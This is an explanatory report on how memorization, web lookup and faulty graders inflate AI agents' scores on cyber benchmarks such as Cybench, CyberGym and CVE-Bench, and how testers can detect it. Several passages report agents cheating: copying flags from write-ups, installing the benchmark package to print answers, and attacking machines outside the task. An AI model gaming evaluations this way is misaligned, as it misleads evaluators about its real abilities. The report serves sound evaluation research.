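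The models were also old by the time the comparison appeared in 2026, so the factor of two may not hold for their successors. A stronger model may have memorized more write-ups, but it can also solve more challenges without them. If it can solve 90% of new challenges, memorization can add at most ten percentage points to its score on old ones.

Milner and colleagues ran six models from 2026 on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The models produced 127 flags that first appeared in their reasoning and not in any program's output. Human reviewers judged that the models had worked out 115 of these, recalled nine and guessed one, while one had leaked and one was unclear. Outright recall of a flag therefore seems rare. But a model can also remember the method from a write-up, carry out the attack and read the flag from the target. That would look like a genuine solve, so nine is the minimum number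 of cases in which memory helped.

Milner and colleagues also found that many recovered flags did not follow a demonstrated exploit. The share that did varied by benchmark, from 62% on Cybench to 87%. Counting only solves with a demonstrated exploit lowered every model's score by 17–23% and changed the ranking. Some of the other flags were exposed in the challenge's files, where an agent could read them without an attack. New challenges can have the same flaw, so replacing old ones would not necessarily fix it.

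### Looking up the answer

Lee and colleagues also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the old challenges. Its average success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models. The researchers found 71 lookups in the logs. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a write-up to solve the challenge. They found clear evidence of lookups for about a fifth of the challenges from 2017 and 2018.

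In a challenge called "1nsayne", the agent got the flag without using a write-up. It installed the NYU CTF Bench Python package, which contains every flag in the benchmark, and printed the one it needed. Packaging a benchmark for researchers' convenience may also make the answers easier for the tested agents to find.

With 71 lookups and 62 extra solves, copying could account for the whole improvement. But the agent would probably have solved some of those challenges without help. Web search also has legitimate uses, and human players routinely search for techniques during a contest. On "target_practice", the agent's search turned up general guides to CTF techniques. The agent then analysed the program, found a function that prints the flag and made the program jump to it. D-CIPHER solved the same challenge without searching. Running the search agent in live contests, where no solutions are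 online yet, would show how much legitimate searching helps.

These 71 cases are sometimes misreported. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls them "memorization events" in its table of earlier work and puts them next to the 29% drop in solves. But the agent had fetched those answers from the internet during the test. The drop, from 49 solves to 35, came from the separate experiment in which the agent was told to ignore prior knowledge.

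The search agent's instructions probably encouraged the lookups. Lee and colleagues' prompt for one category of challenge required the agent to begin with a web search, and its example plan suggested researching "techniques and solutions". The 71 cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would look for answers unprompted.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs from CAISI, a government evaluator, an agent solved the task by looking up a flag or walkthrough. The agents could reach the internet through their ordinary coding tools. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, but none for the other models it checked, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o.

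The 0.3% figure is low partly because it covers many models that never succeeded this way. If GPT-5's three cases each involved a different challenge, they affected 7.5% of the benchmark for that model. CAISI also found that every model tried to guess at least one Cybench flag from clues in the task description, but none of the guesses worked. Guessing is a much smaller problem than lookup because the flags are long.

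Newer models behave similarly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that every model the institute examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking computers outside the task. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, but that covers all kinds of cheating, so the rate for looking up solutions can be no higher.

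AISI counts attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. Its staff read the transcripts before publishing a capability score, and they know of no successful cheating in the results they have released. Looking up answers online can therefore inflate scores mainly when evaluators leave the internet connection open and do not read the logs.

Online write-ups would still give agents a large advantage if the flags were hidden. Zhuo and colleagues measured this while collecting training data for CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 working challenges. They found matching write-ups for 150 of the challenges, deleted the flags and gave the rest of the text to six models as hints. The average number of solves rose from 168 to 217. Only the 150 challenges with write-ups could have benefited, so the hints produced about one extra solve for every three such challenges. Many models still failed to turn the hints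 into a working attack.

### Training on write-ups

Developers can also use write-ups to train a model before any test. Write-ups are not ideal training material for an agent because they describe the successful solution and leave out most of the commands, program output and wrong turns. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, used language models to invent the missing parts.

One model played a contestant who had the task description but neither the write-up nor the flag. A second model, which had both, played the command line and made up realistic output for each command the contestant typed. It could also insert a small hint when the contestant got stuck. Zhuo and colleagues kept only the sessions that ended with the correct flag and passed several other checks. The 6,188 write-ups yielded 9,464 sessions short enough to train on.

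The training raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 4.7% to 13.5% on NYU CTF Bench (nine solves to 26) and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench (two solves to seven). Cybench is the smaller benchmark, and a few lucky solves could change its result noticeably.

For CTF-Dojo, the same team used real challenges instead of simulated ones. Language models attempted them, sometimes with the redacted write-ups as hints, and the team trained Qwen3 on 486 successful sessions. The 32B model's average score across three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, close to the 33.4% it reached when trained on the much larger set of simulated sessions.

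In both projects, the team tried to keep the test challenges out of the training data. For *Cyber-Zero*, they discarded every write-up from the contests that the benchmarks draw on. For *CTF-Dojo*, they removed three challenges that also appeared in the benchmarks. They also deleted the hints from the finished sessions, and two of the researchers checked a fifth of the sessions for leftover text. Discarding whole contests is safer, because two challenges from the same organisers can share code or rely on the same trick.

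Neither approach affects what Qwen3 had learned before the project began, and its original training may well have included write-ups of CSAW challenges. Comparing the model's performance before and after the extra training removes part of this problem, since any memorized solutions were available both times. But practice on CTF challenges could also make a model better at using solutions it had already partly memorized.

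Zhuo and colleagues left the contests that the test challenges came from out of the training. This made the training more like work on heuristic detection, in which an antivirus vendor studies old malware to catch new malware. Training on write-ups of the test challenges would have been much the same as adding a signature for every virus on the WildList. The results support this comparison. TGSoft's antivirus product detected the whole WildList but less than half of other recent malware, whereas the trained models improved on three sets of challenges that the researchers had kept out of the training.

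All three sets consist of CTF challenges, so the improvement could reflect tuning to that style of task. The models may also have learned to use the test software, because Zhuo and colleagues wrote the training sessions in the format of EnIGMA and then tested the models in an improved version of it. One small model, which other researchers had trained to repair software, solved nothing on any of the benchmarks before this training. Afterwards it solved 46.2% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges. It seems unlikely that the model had no relevant skill beforehand, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give commands in the expected form.

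Training can also pass shortcuts from one model to the next. Milner and colleagues point out that for CTF-Dojo, a session counted as successful if it produced the right flag, however the agent got it. If an agent found a flag left in a file, that session could become a training example, and the next model would learn to search for exposed flags.

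## Do benchmarks built from real software vulnerabilities go stale in the same way?

Scores on vulnerability benchmarks approach the maximum about as quickly as scores on CTF benchmarks, but remembered answers seem to explain less of the rise. The best score on CyberGym, a large benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, rose from about 20% in mid-2025 to 83.1% in April 2026. In published comparisons, agents did about as well on vulnerabilities disclosed after their models' knowledge cutoffs as on older ones, whereas antivirus products often did much worse on malware newer than the products. But the agent comparisons used weaker models than those that now score above 80%, so remembered answers may still explain part of the later rise.

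### How CyberGym works

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find ones that crash them. It builds the programs with sanitizers, extra checks that force a crash when a program uses memory it should not touch. After reporting a flaw, OSS-Fuzz keeps running the crashing input to see whether the developers have fixed it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,507 of these flaws, from 188 C and C++ projects, into tasks.

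OSS-Fuzz shows on which day a flaw disappeared, but developers may have changed the code many times that day. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the version in the middle of the day's changes. If that version still crashed, the fix came later, and otherwise it came earlier. They repeated this until they found the exact change, which gave them the program just before and just after the fix. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the developers' note on the fix as a short description of the flaw. Wang and colleagues dropped tasks with uninformative notes and checked that each original input crashed only the version before the fix.

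The agent has to produce its own crashing input, known as a proof of concept. It can try an input, read the program's output and try again. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty:

| Level | What the agent receives | Real situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the fix | Searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw | Working from a public report |
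| 2 | The same, plus a trace of the functions involved in the crash | Working from a detailed report |
| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the repaired code | Studying a patch to attack systems that lack it |

Most published scores are for level 1. In one level 1 task, an agent running GPT-4.1 was told that an image program mishandles MNG files when a part called mng_LOOP is shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function named in the task description and found a sample MNG file among the project's tests. It made a copy with a malformed mng_LOOP part, but this did not crash the program. The program crashed after the agent added one more byte.

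An input counts only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. This rule rejects some valuable finds. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 759 inputs also crashed the repaired version. Some exposed 18 incomplete fixes, and the researchers corrected those tasks. Another 35 still crashed the newest version and revealed nine previously unreported flaws.

### From 18% to 84%

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks in the original paper, the best result on the full benchmark. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks when it was allowed to reason at length. The later scores below come from system cards that Anthropic published in April 2026 and Anthropic published in June. They cover all 1,507 tasks at level 1, with one attempt at each:

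| Model | Published | Described flaw reproduced | Any crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | June 2025 | 17.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 65% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 67% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 78.1% | 95.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 83.8% | 99.4% |

Anthropic dropped CyberGym from the Mythos 5.1 system card "due to saturation". *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, says that several companies now claim scores above 90%. It does not name them or say how many attempts their agents had, and the highest Anthropic score given above is 83.8%. The claims may be true, but they are much weaker evidence than the scores in the table.

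The highest achievable score on CyberGym is probably below 100%. Epoch AI estimates in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated even at scores below 95%, because the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts.

Mythos 5's failures support this. It failed to crash the program in only about nine of the 1,507 tasks, but in about 235 others it crashed the program without ever triggering the right flaw. A company could therefore gain many points by teaching its agent to check which flaw it has hit. That would be useful in some security work, but it would not make the agent much better at breaking software.

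### How much of the rise is skill?

Some of the rise comes from more generous test conditions. To save money, Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for most models and stopped each agent after 100 steps. With reasoning turned up, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0%. Anthropic first reported 67% for Opus 4.6, then 74% for the same model in a note in a later system card. Epoch AI uses the higher figure.

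Tuning may also account for some of it. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By late 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it benefits from this claim. Still, if the claim is roughly right, a small company can raise its scores much faster than new models come out.

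Better settings and tuning are unlikely to explain a rise from 18% to 83%. Agents have also become good at finding flaws that no model could have memorized. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, the same order as their CyberGym scores. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, found with several Claude models. That total also reflects how much money Anthropic and its partners spent on the search, so it does not measure how much the models improved.

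Remembered answers are harder to rule out. Of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws, 1,368 come from a public collection that ends in July 2024, and a model may have read the reports, the fixes and the discussions about them. Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, did the same with a harder benchmark, in which the agent gets no description and must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it:

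| Benchmark | Model | Flaws from before the cutoff | Flaws from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| CyberGym | o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
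| CyberGym-E2E | GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In five of the seven rows the two scores are almost the same. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 did noticeably worse on newer flaws, but the newer groups are small (142 flaws for GPT-4.1), so chance could have produced these gaps or hidden others of similar size.

Another result from GPT-4.1 suggests that its gap was chance. Memory should help most at level 0, where the agent gets no description, because an agent that recalls the old report knows where to look. Yet at level 0, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and the same share of the newer ones (five of 142).

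Memory should help less at level 1, because the description already contains much of what the model might have remembered. The agent still has to produce a crashing input, and for about two-thirds of the tasks the original input is longer than 100 bytes. A model is less likely to have memorized a long, malformed file than the short flag in a CTF write-up.

The results from CyberGym-E2E are harder to interpret because the agent gets credit for fixing any flaw, while the comparison uses the date of the original one. In the main test, Opus 4.5 found and fixed a flaw in 19.2% of the tasks, but its fix stopped the original crash in only 7.6% of them, so about 60% of its successes were apparently fixes for a different flaw. A comparison by date would be more informative if it counted only fixes for the original flaw.

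CyberGym can no longer provide this kind of check for new models. Its newest flaw dates from 21 April 2025, before Opus 4.5's knowledge cutoff in May 2025. For Opus 4.5 and models with later cutoffs, the benchmark contains only known flaws, like an antivirus test in which the vendor could have obtained every sample. The scores above 80% came from models released after Opus 4.5.

Endor Labs, a security company, has found more direct signs of memorization on a benchmark that scores coding agents on security. Some agents reproduced long comments from the original project word for word, or cited a vulnerability's catalogue number that appeared nowhere in the task or the code. The company excludes these cases from what it calls its fair score. This method misses copying that leaves no obvious traces, so a model that remembered the original code and rewrote it in a different form would still get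 full credit.

### CVE-Bench and its grading errors

Grading errors have distorted scores on CVE-Bench more clearly than memorization has. *CVE-Bench* (2025) uses 40 web application vulnerabilities from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as stealing data, logging in as an administrator or making the application contact a forbidden server. Preparing each vulnerability took 5 to 24 hours of work, according to Yan, which helps explain why there are only 40. The best of the first agents exploited 10% of the vulnerabilities without a description of the flaw and 12.5% with one.

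The appendix to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools, describes two grading errors that a 2025 audit found. One affected SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. A common test is to insert a SLEEP command and see whether the reply is delayed. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's logs, but a logged command may never have run. According to the audit, this could inflate results by 32.5%.

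The other error was that the agent shared a network with the forbidden server, so it could contact the server directly and get credit without attacking the application. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

*CyberEvolver* also gives rough scores before and after the corrections for agents that had a description and five attempts. The best score was about 57.5% with the faulty SQL check and about 12.5% with a corrected one, the same as in the original paper. The 45-point drop is larger than the audit's 32.5%, so neither figure should be treated as exact, but either error is large enough to make a weak agent look strong.

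Another error remained after these were corrected. In the tasks based on WordPress, the grader recorded the application's initial state and gave credit if anything changed later. Sometimes it made that record before WordPress had finished setting up its database, so WordPress's own start-up changes counted as a successful attack even if the agent did nothing. These errors have nothing to do with age, since they affected CVE-Bench from the beginning, but they make it harder to measure progress. A rise in scores from one year to the next could come from better agents or from agents that trigger the errors more often.

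This makes the highest published score difficult to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90% of 34 CVE-Bench tasks without a description or source code. OpenAI used version 1.0, which predates the corrections. PenForge and AXE, two other agents published at about the same time, scored 20.5% and 25%, but were tested under different conditions. The gap could reflect a much better model, the faulty grader or both. Running GPT-5.3-Codex on version 2.1 would show how much the grader mattered.

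Memory could also affect scores on CVE-Bench, even though OpenAI's test is meant to resemble a zero-day attack. All 40 vulnerabilities were public by March 2025, and GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, had a knowledge cutoff of August 2025. An agent that recognised the application and its version might recall the flaw without being told about it. CVE-Bench is too small to usefully compare scores by disclosure date, because a single task changes the score by 2.5 points.

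### Newer flaws and harder tasks

Benchmarks introduced in 2026 still separate models that look alike on CyberGym. Anthropic ran three of its models on several tests:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: described flaw reproduced | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: memory error triggered without any hint | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench: average share of 16 attack steps | 40% | 69% | 78% |
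| Firefox 147: full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws from after 2024 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Firefox test uses flaws fixed in the next version of the browser. The newness of these flaws is probably not the main reason for the larger gaps. To pass CyberGym, an agent only has to crash a program, but for a full exploit it must take control of the program and make it run the agent's commands. Opus 4.8 could usually cause a crash but rarely achieve a full exploit.

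The Firefox test also went stale quickly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 later produced an exploit in 98% of its 250 attempts. Agents could choose among 50 types of crash, but Anthropic found that almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs. Antivirus laboratories group similar samples so that a test doesn't appear more varied than it is.

Scores have more room to rise on ExploitGym, a successor to CyberGym. It contains 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gives the agent an input that triggers each flaw. According to Yan, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them with a limit of two hours per flaw, and 204 with a limit of six. With the usual defences switched on, it exploited 45. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can lead to a full exploit with the defences off, so the six-hour result is already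 about a third of the practical maximum.

The tasks set by Shi and colleagues were harder because the agent had no description of the flaw. With no cost limit, Opus 4.6 found and repaired some flaw in 62.6% of their 920 tasks, but it fixed the original flaw in only 26.2%. At level 1 of CyberGym, where the agent has a description, the same model reproduced 67–74% of the flaws. The difficulty of repair explains little of this difference, because Opus 4.6 repaired 85.8% of the flaws when it had the crashing input. The main difficulty was finding the original flaw among hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A low score for the original flaw can understate what the agent achieved, since it may have stopped after finding another real flaw.

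CyberGym-E2E draws partly on the same old flaws as CyberGym, so its lower scores do not show how models perform on new flaws. Tests on flaws disclosed after a model's knowledge cutoff are better evidence, and they suggest real skill. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos on Windows and Firefox flaws disclosed in January and February, after its cutoff. Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of 21 flaws and built eight working exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. For Firefox, it turned eight of 18 security patches into exploits.

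The 86% is close to Mythos Preview's 83.1% on CyberGym, as one would expect if memory contributed little to the CyberGym score. But Mythos reached the 86% by working from the patches, which reveal more than CyberGym's descriptions, and 21 flaws are too few for a precise comparison.

A benchmark of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, gives a similar result. SCONE-Bench contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them, or 51%. Yan reports that Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts, or 65%, in a separate set that thieves had exploited only after the model's knowledge cutoff. The newer set is again small, but there is no sign that newer flaws were harder to exploit.

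A recent benchmark may contain old flaws. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports that the company's newest Mythos model scored 89.6% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, but it does not date the flaws. If they are older than the models' knowledge cutoffs, the models could have recalled some of them from training.

### When remembering a flaw is useful

An attacker can use vulnerabilities that an agent has memorised, although contamination is usually treated as a fault in a test. Axios notes that most cyberattacks target known vulnerabilities that companies have not yet patched. An agent that recognises an old version of a program and has memorised how to break into it is dangerous to anyone still running that version. Antivirus vendors could similarly argue that detecting old malware was useful while it was still spreading, as Netsky was.

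Fixes also take time to reach users. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 (12%) of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed by November 2026. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, but a fix protects users only once they install it. Many of these flaws will therefore remain exploitable long after their details become public and enter the training data of later models.

Even so, a high score on old flaws can overstate how much a model would help an attacker. If a working exploit is already online, the attacker can download it, and a model that has memorized it saves only a little time. A model helps more when the public report describes the flaw but includes no exploit. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. An agent that does this quickly gives an attacker something the report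 doesn't, whether or not the report was in the model's training data.

CyberGym includes flaws disclosed as early as 2017 and counts each one equally, although some affect versions that hardly anyone still uses. The WildList, which included a Windows 95 virus, had the same weakness. To measure the danger from known flaws, a benchmark would need to favour those still present on many systems and require a working exploit, since a crash is often only the first step of an attack.

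When a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can find new flaws, the model's memory of old ones distorts the result. Remembering bugs in other programs doesn't help a developer check a new one. Level 0 of CyberGym appears to measure the ability to find new flaws, but it may partly measure recall if the model was trained on the old reports. To avoid this, testers need a steady supply of flaws that are newer than the model or unknown to everyone.

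A high score on known flaws also does not predict how many new ones a model will find in a particular program. Mythos Preview reproduced 83.1% of the flaws in CyberGym, which includes curl, a widely used data transfer tool. When curl's maintainers used Mythos Preview on their current code, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. Other AI tools had already searched that code thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. An attacker targeting computers that still run an old version of curl would have many more flaws to choose from.

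## How can a tester tell remembered answers from skill?

Testers can often prove that an agent looked up an answer or recited a flag, but rarely whether it devised the method behind a working attack or learned it from a write-up. They can estimate how much memory raises the score on a whole benchmark, but they need a model that never saw the old tasks and usually several hundred tasks. Cybench and CVE-Bench have only 40 each.

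### Two models and two sets of tasks

The simplest check is to run a model on old and new tasks and compare the scores. But a lower score on the new tasks may only mean they are harder, just as the malware in Virus Bulletin's RAP test was probably harder to detect in some rounds than in others.

A second model can help separate the two explanations if its knowledge cutoff is earlier than both sets. In this invented example, developers trained Model B after people had published the old tasks and their solutions, but before anyone had published the new ones:

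| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cutoff before both sets) | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| B (trained after the old tasks came out) | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Model A cannot have remembered either set, so the gap between its scores on the two sets must come from a difference in difficulty or from chance. Model B's gap is 15 points wider, and memory could explain those extra points.

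The 15-point figure assumes that harder tasks lower every model's score by the same number of points. That can't always be true, because a model that scored 3% on the old tasks can't drop by 5 points. Comparing odds avoids this problem. A's score fell from 20% to 15%. A score of 20% is one success for every four failures, or odds of 0.25, and 15% is odds of about 0.18, so A's odds fell by 29%. The same reduction would take B's odds from 1 on the old tasks to 0.71, a score of about 41%. B scored 30%, so the unexplained shortfall is about 11 points.

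Other assumptions fit A's scores equally well. Perhaps a quarter of the new tasks are impossible for both models and the rest are exactly as hard as the old ones:

| Assumption about the new tasks | Predicted score for B | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Every model loses 5 points | 45% | 15 points |
| Every model's odds fall by 29% | 41% | 11 points |
| A quarter are impossible, the rest unchanged | 37.5% | 7.5 points |

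The odds method is based on the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the logarithm of a person's odds of answering a question correctly equals the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If every new task is harder by the same amount, every AI model's log-odds of solving a task fall by that amount. The log-odds of average scores, though, fall by exactly that amount only when all the tasks in a set are equally difficult. CTF sets usually mix easy challenges with nearly impossible ones, so a tester should check whether the conclusion holds under more than one assumption.

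The method also assumes that B has not improved more at the old kind of task than at the new kind. If the old set contained more cryptography and B's developers had improved its mathematics, B's gap would widen even with no remembered answers. Both models need the same tools and spending limits.

Finding a suitable Model A is difficult. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to sort models by whether they could have seen general benchmarks. For nine of the 11 benchmarks, none of the models in a set of 12 was old enough to be clean. A set of 69 models included a few clean ones, but they were old and weak. The estimated effect on a mathematics benchmark also changed sign depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged it.

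Cyber benchmarks have the same problem. The comparison between old CTF challenges (14.4%) and live contests (6.3%) included no model that predated all the old challenges, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Models could also score similarly on CyberGym's older and newer flaws despite some memorization, if the newer flaws happened to be easier.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes another way to control for difficulty. Its contamination test estimates each item's difficulty from the share of older, clean models that solve it, then compares items of equal difficulty. This would reveal little about hard hacking tasks, because the older models solved almost none of them. Cybench records how long human teams took, which might be a better measure of difficulty, although those times depend on which teams entered the contest.

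### Why 40 tasks are too few

Suppose each set in the invented example had 40 tasks, so that Model A solved eight old tasks and six new ones. If it had solved only four new ones, the odds method would have predicted 31% for Model B, and almost all of the shortfall would have disappeared. Whether B appeared to be remembering answers would therefore have depended on how the weaker model, A, did on two tasks.

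The standard error measures how much a score is likely to vary by chance. For a score p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% on 40 tasks, it is about 8 percentage points, and for the difference between scores on two such sets, it is about 11. The 15-point extra gap depends on four scores, which raises its standard error to about 14 points if the results are independent, so a benchmark this small cannot reliably show an effect of that size.

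Xiao and Cheng treat an effect as detectable if it is at least 2.8 times its standard error, which gives an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. By that rule, a tester would need about 260 tasks in each set to detect the 15-point gap, or about 720 if the same scores are compared in log-odds. The number needed may be somewhat lower, because both models tend to fail the same hard tasks, which cancels some of the chance variation.

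Running each task many times reduces the effect of randomness in the agent's behaviour, but the same 40 tasks may still be unusually easy or hard for one of the models.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual formula for standard error is also unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model solves all 40 tasks in a set, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model's true success rate is certainly 100%. But a model with a slightly lower true rate could also solve all 40 by luck.

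New vulnerabilities can be even scarcer. KEX-bench, a benchmark of flaws in kernels (the core programs of operating systems), included only three distinct vulnerabilities from after the models' cutoffs. They differed in platform and difficulty, so *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) gives no combined success rate for old and new flaws. That was right, because one success would have changed the score on the new flaws by 33 percentage points.

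### Tracing where a flag came from

An execution trace records an agent's commands and their output, often with some of the model's reasoning. It lets a tester examine one solve at a time, without a second model or set of tasks.

Milner and colleagues used traces to classify the flags recovered by their six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put each of the 1,435 attempts in chronological order and found where the flag first appeared. An AI judge then looked for the first step that exploited the target. They counted a solve as genuine if the flag came from the target after that step, but not if it came from the target without a demonstrated attack. Human reviewers examined every flag that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

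| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| The model had worked it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target had exposed it | 151 | 14.3% |
| The model had recalled it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Exposed flags were almost nine times as common as recalled and looked-up flags combined, so a tester who blamed every suspicious solve on contamination would usually have chosen the wrong fix.

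To check the classification, security researchers judged 92 cases again without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases without a demonstrated exploit. If the researchers were right about every disagreement and the sample was representative, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves and 20 of the 151 exposed flags would be misclassified. These errors would outnumber the 17 cases of recall and lookup, so the method is much more reliable for the large categories than for the small ones.

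A tester can use an agent's trace to see whether it got a flag without solving the challenge. In one InterCode challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to run, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In a Cybench challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it found the organisers' write-up on GitHub and took the flag from there. In both cases the test environment had failed first, which suggests that repairing broken tasks may prevent some recall and lookup.

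A tester cannot easily replace this analysis with a search for suspicious commands. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword detector, which flagged 28% of the solves with a demonstrated attack and 29% of the unsupported ones. A command that prints all the readable text in a program may be sensible analysis, or it may just reveal an exposed flag.

CAISI also uses AI reviewers, which at first flagged many legitimate CTF solutions as unintended. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the official solutions. CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewers and has people check apparent cheating, but warns that its system may still miss some cases.

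A trace can therefore prove that an agent looked up a particular answer, and sometimes that it recited one. Counting these cases across a benchmark gives only a minimum for how many solves relied on lookup or memory, because some of the 770 genuine solves may have used a remembered method.

### Asking for the answer without the files

Testers can look for memorized answers more directly by giving a model only a task's description. Without the program or the encrypted message, the model should almost never be able to work out the exact flag by skill alone.

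Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reveree* with 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which a solver has to work out what a compiled program does. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF, a contest for beginners, and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). None of the models produced a complete flag for any NYU CTF Bench challenge.

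Partial matches were more common. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each matched at least part of the flag in 25.9% of the picoCTF challenges, compared with at most 3.3% for any model on NYU CTF Bench. Partial matches are weaker evidence because four consecutive characters counted as a match, and a model could guess that many from the challenge description if the flag contains related words.

OpenAI used a more persistent version of this test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents repair real bugs in Python software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that GPT-5 prompted three other models for up to 15 turns per task, changing its approach as it went. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one repair, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

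GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. Some hints still revealed a lot. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told that the software should not query a database when the username was missing, and a competent programmer could guess most of the repair from that. The word-for-word comment is much better evidence of memory.

Even if a model reproduces a document exactly, it may not have trained on that document. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a model can complete a text that a standard search for overlapping passages would not find in its training data. This matters less for a benchmark than in a copyright dispute, because a model that can reproduce a flag from memory has the answer wherever it came from.

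If a model recites a task's answer without seeing the files, it could have used that answer when it later solved the task, but the tester has to read the trace to check. A model that fails to recite the flag may still remember the method. The share of answers recited across a benchmark shows that there is some contamination, but not how much it raised the score.

### Canary strings

Benchmark files sometimes contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters. Before training a model, developers can remove documents that contain the string. If the finished model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on something that included it.

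*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the canary string of BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks from 2022. The models may not have learned the string from BIG-bench itself, because other benchmarks have built their own canaries around it and blog posts about evaluation contain it too. According to the post, Google does not filter its data by canary and uses other methods to remove benchmark material.

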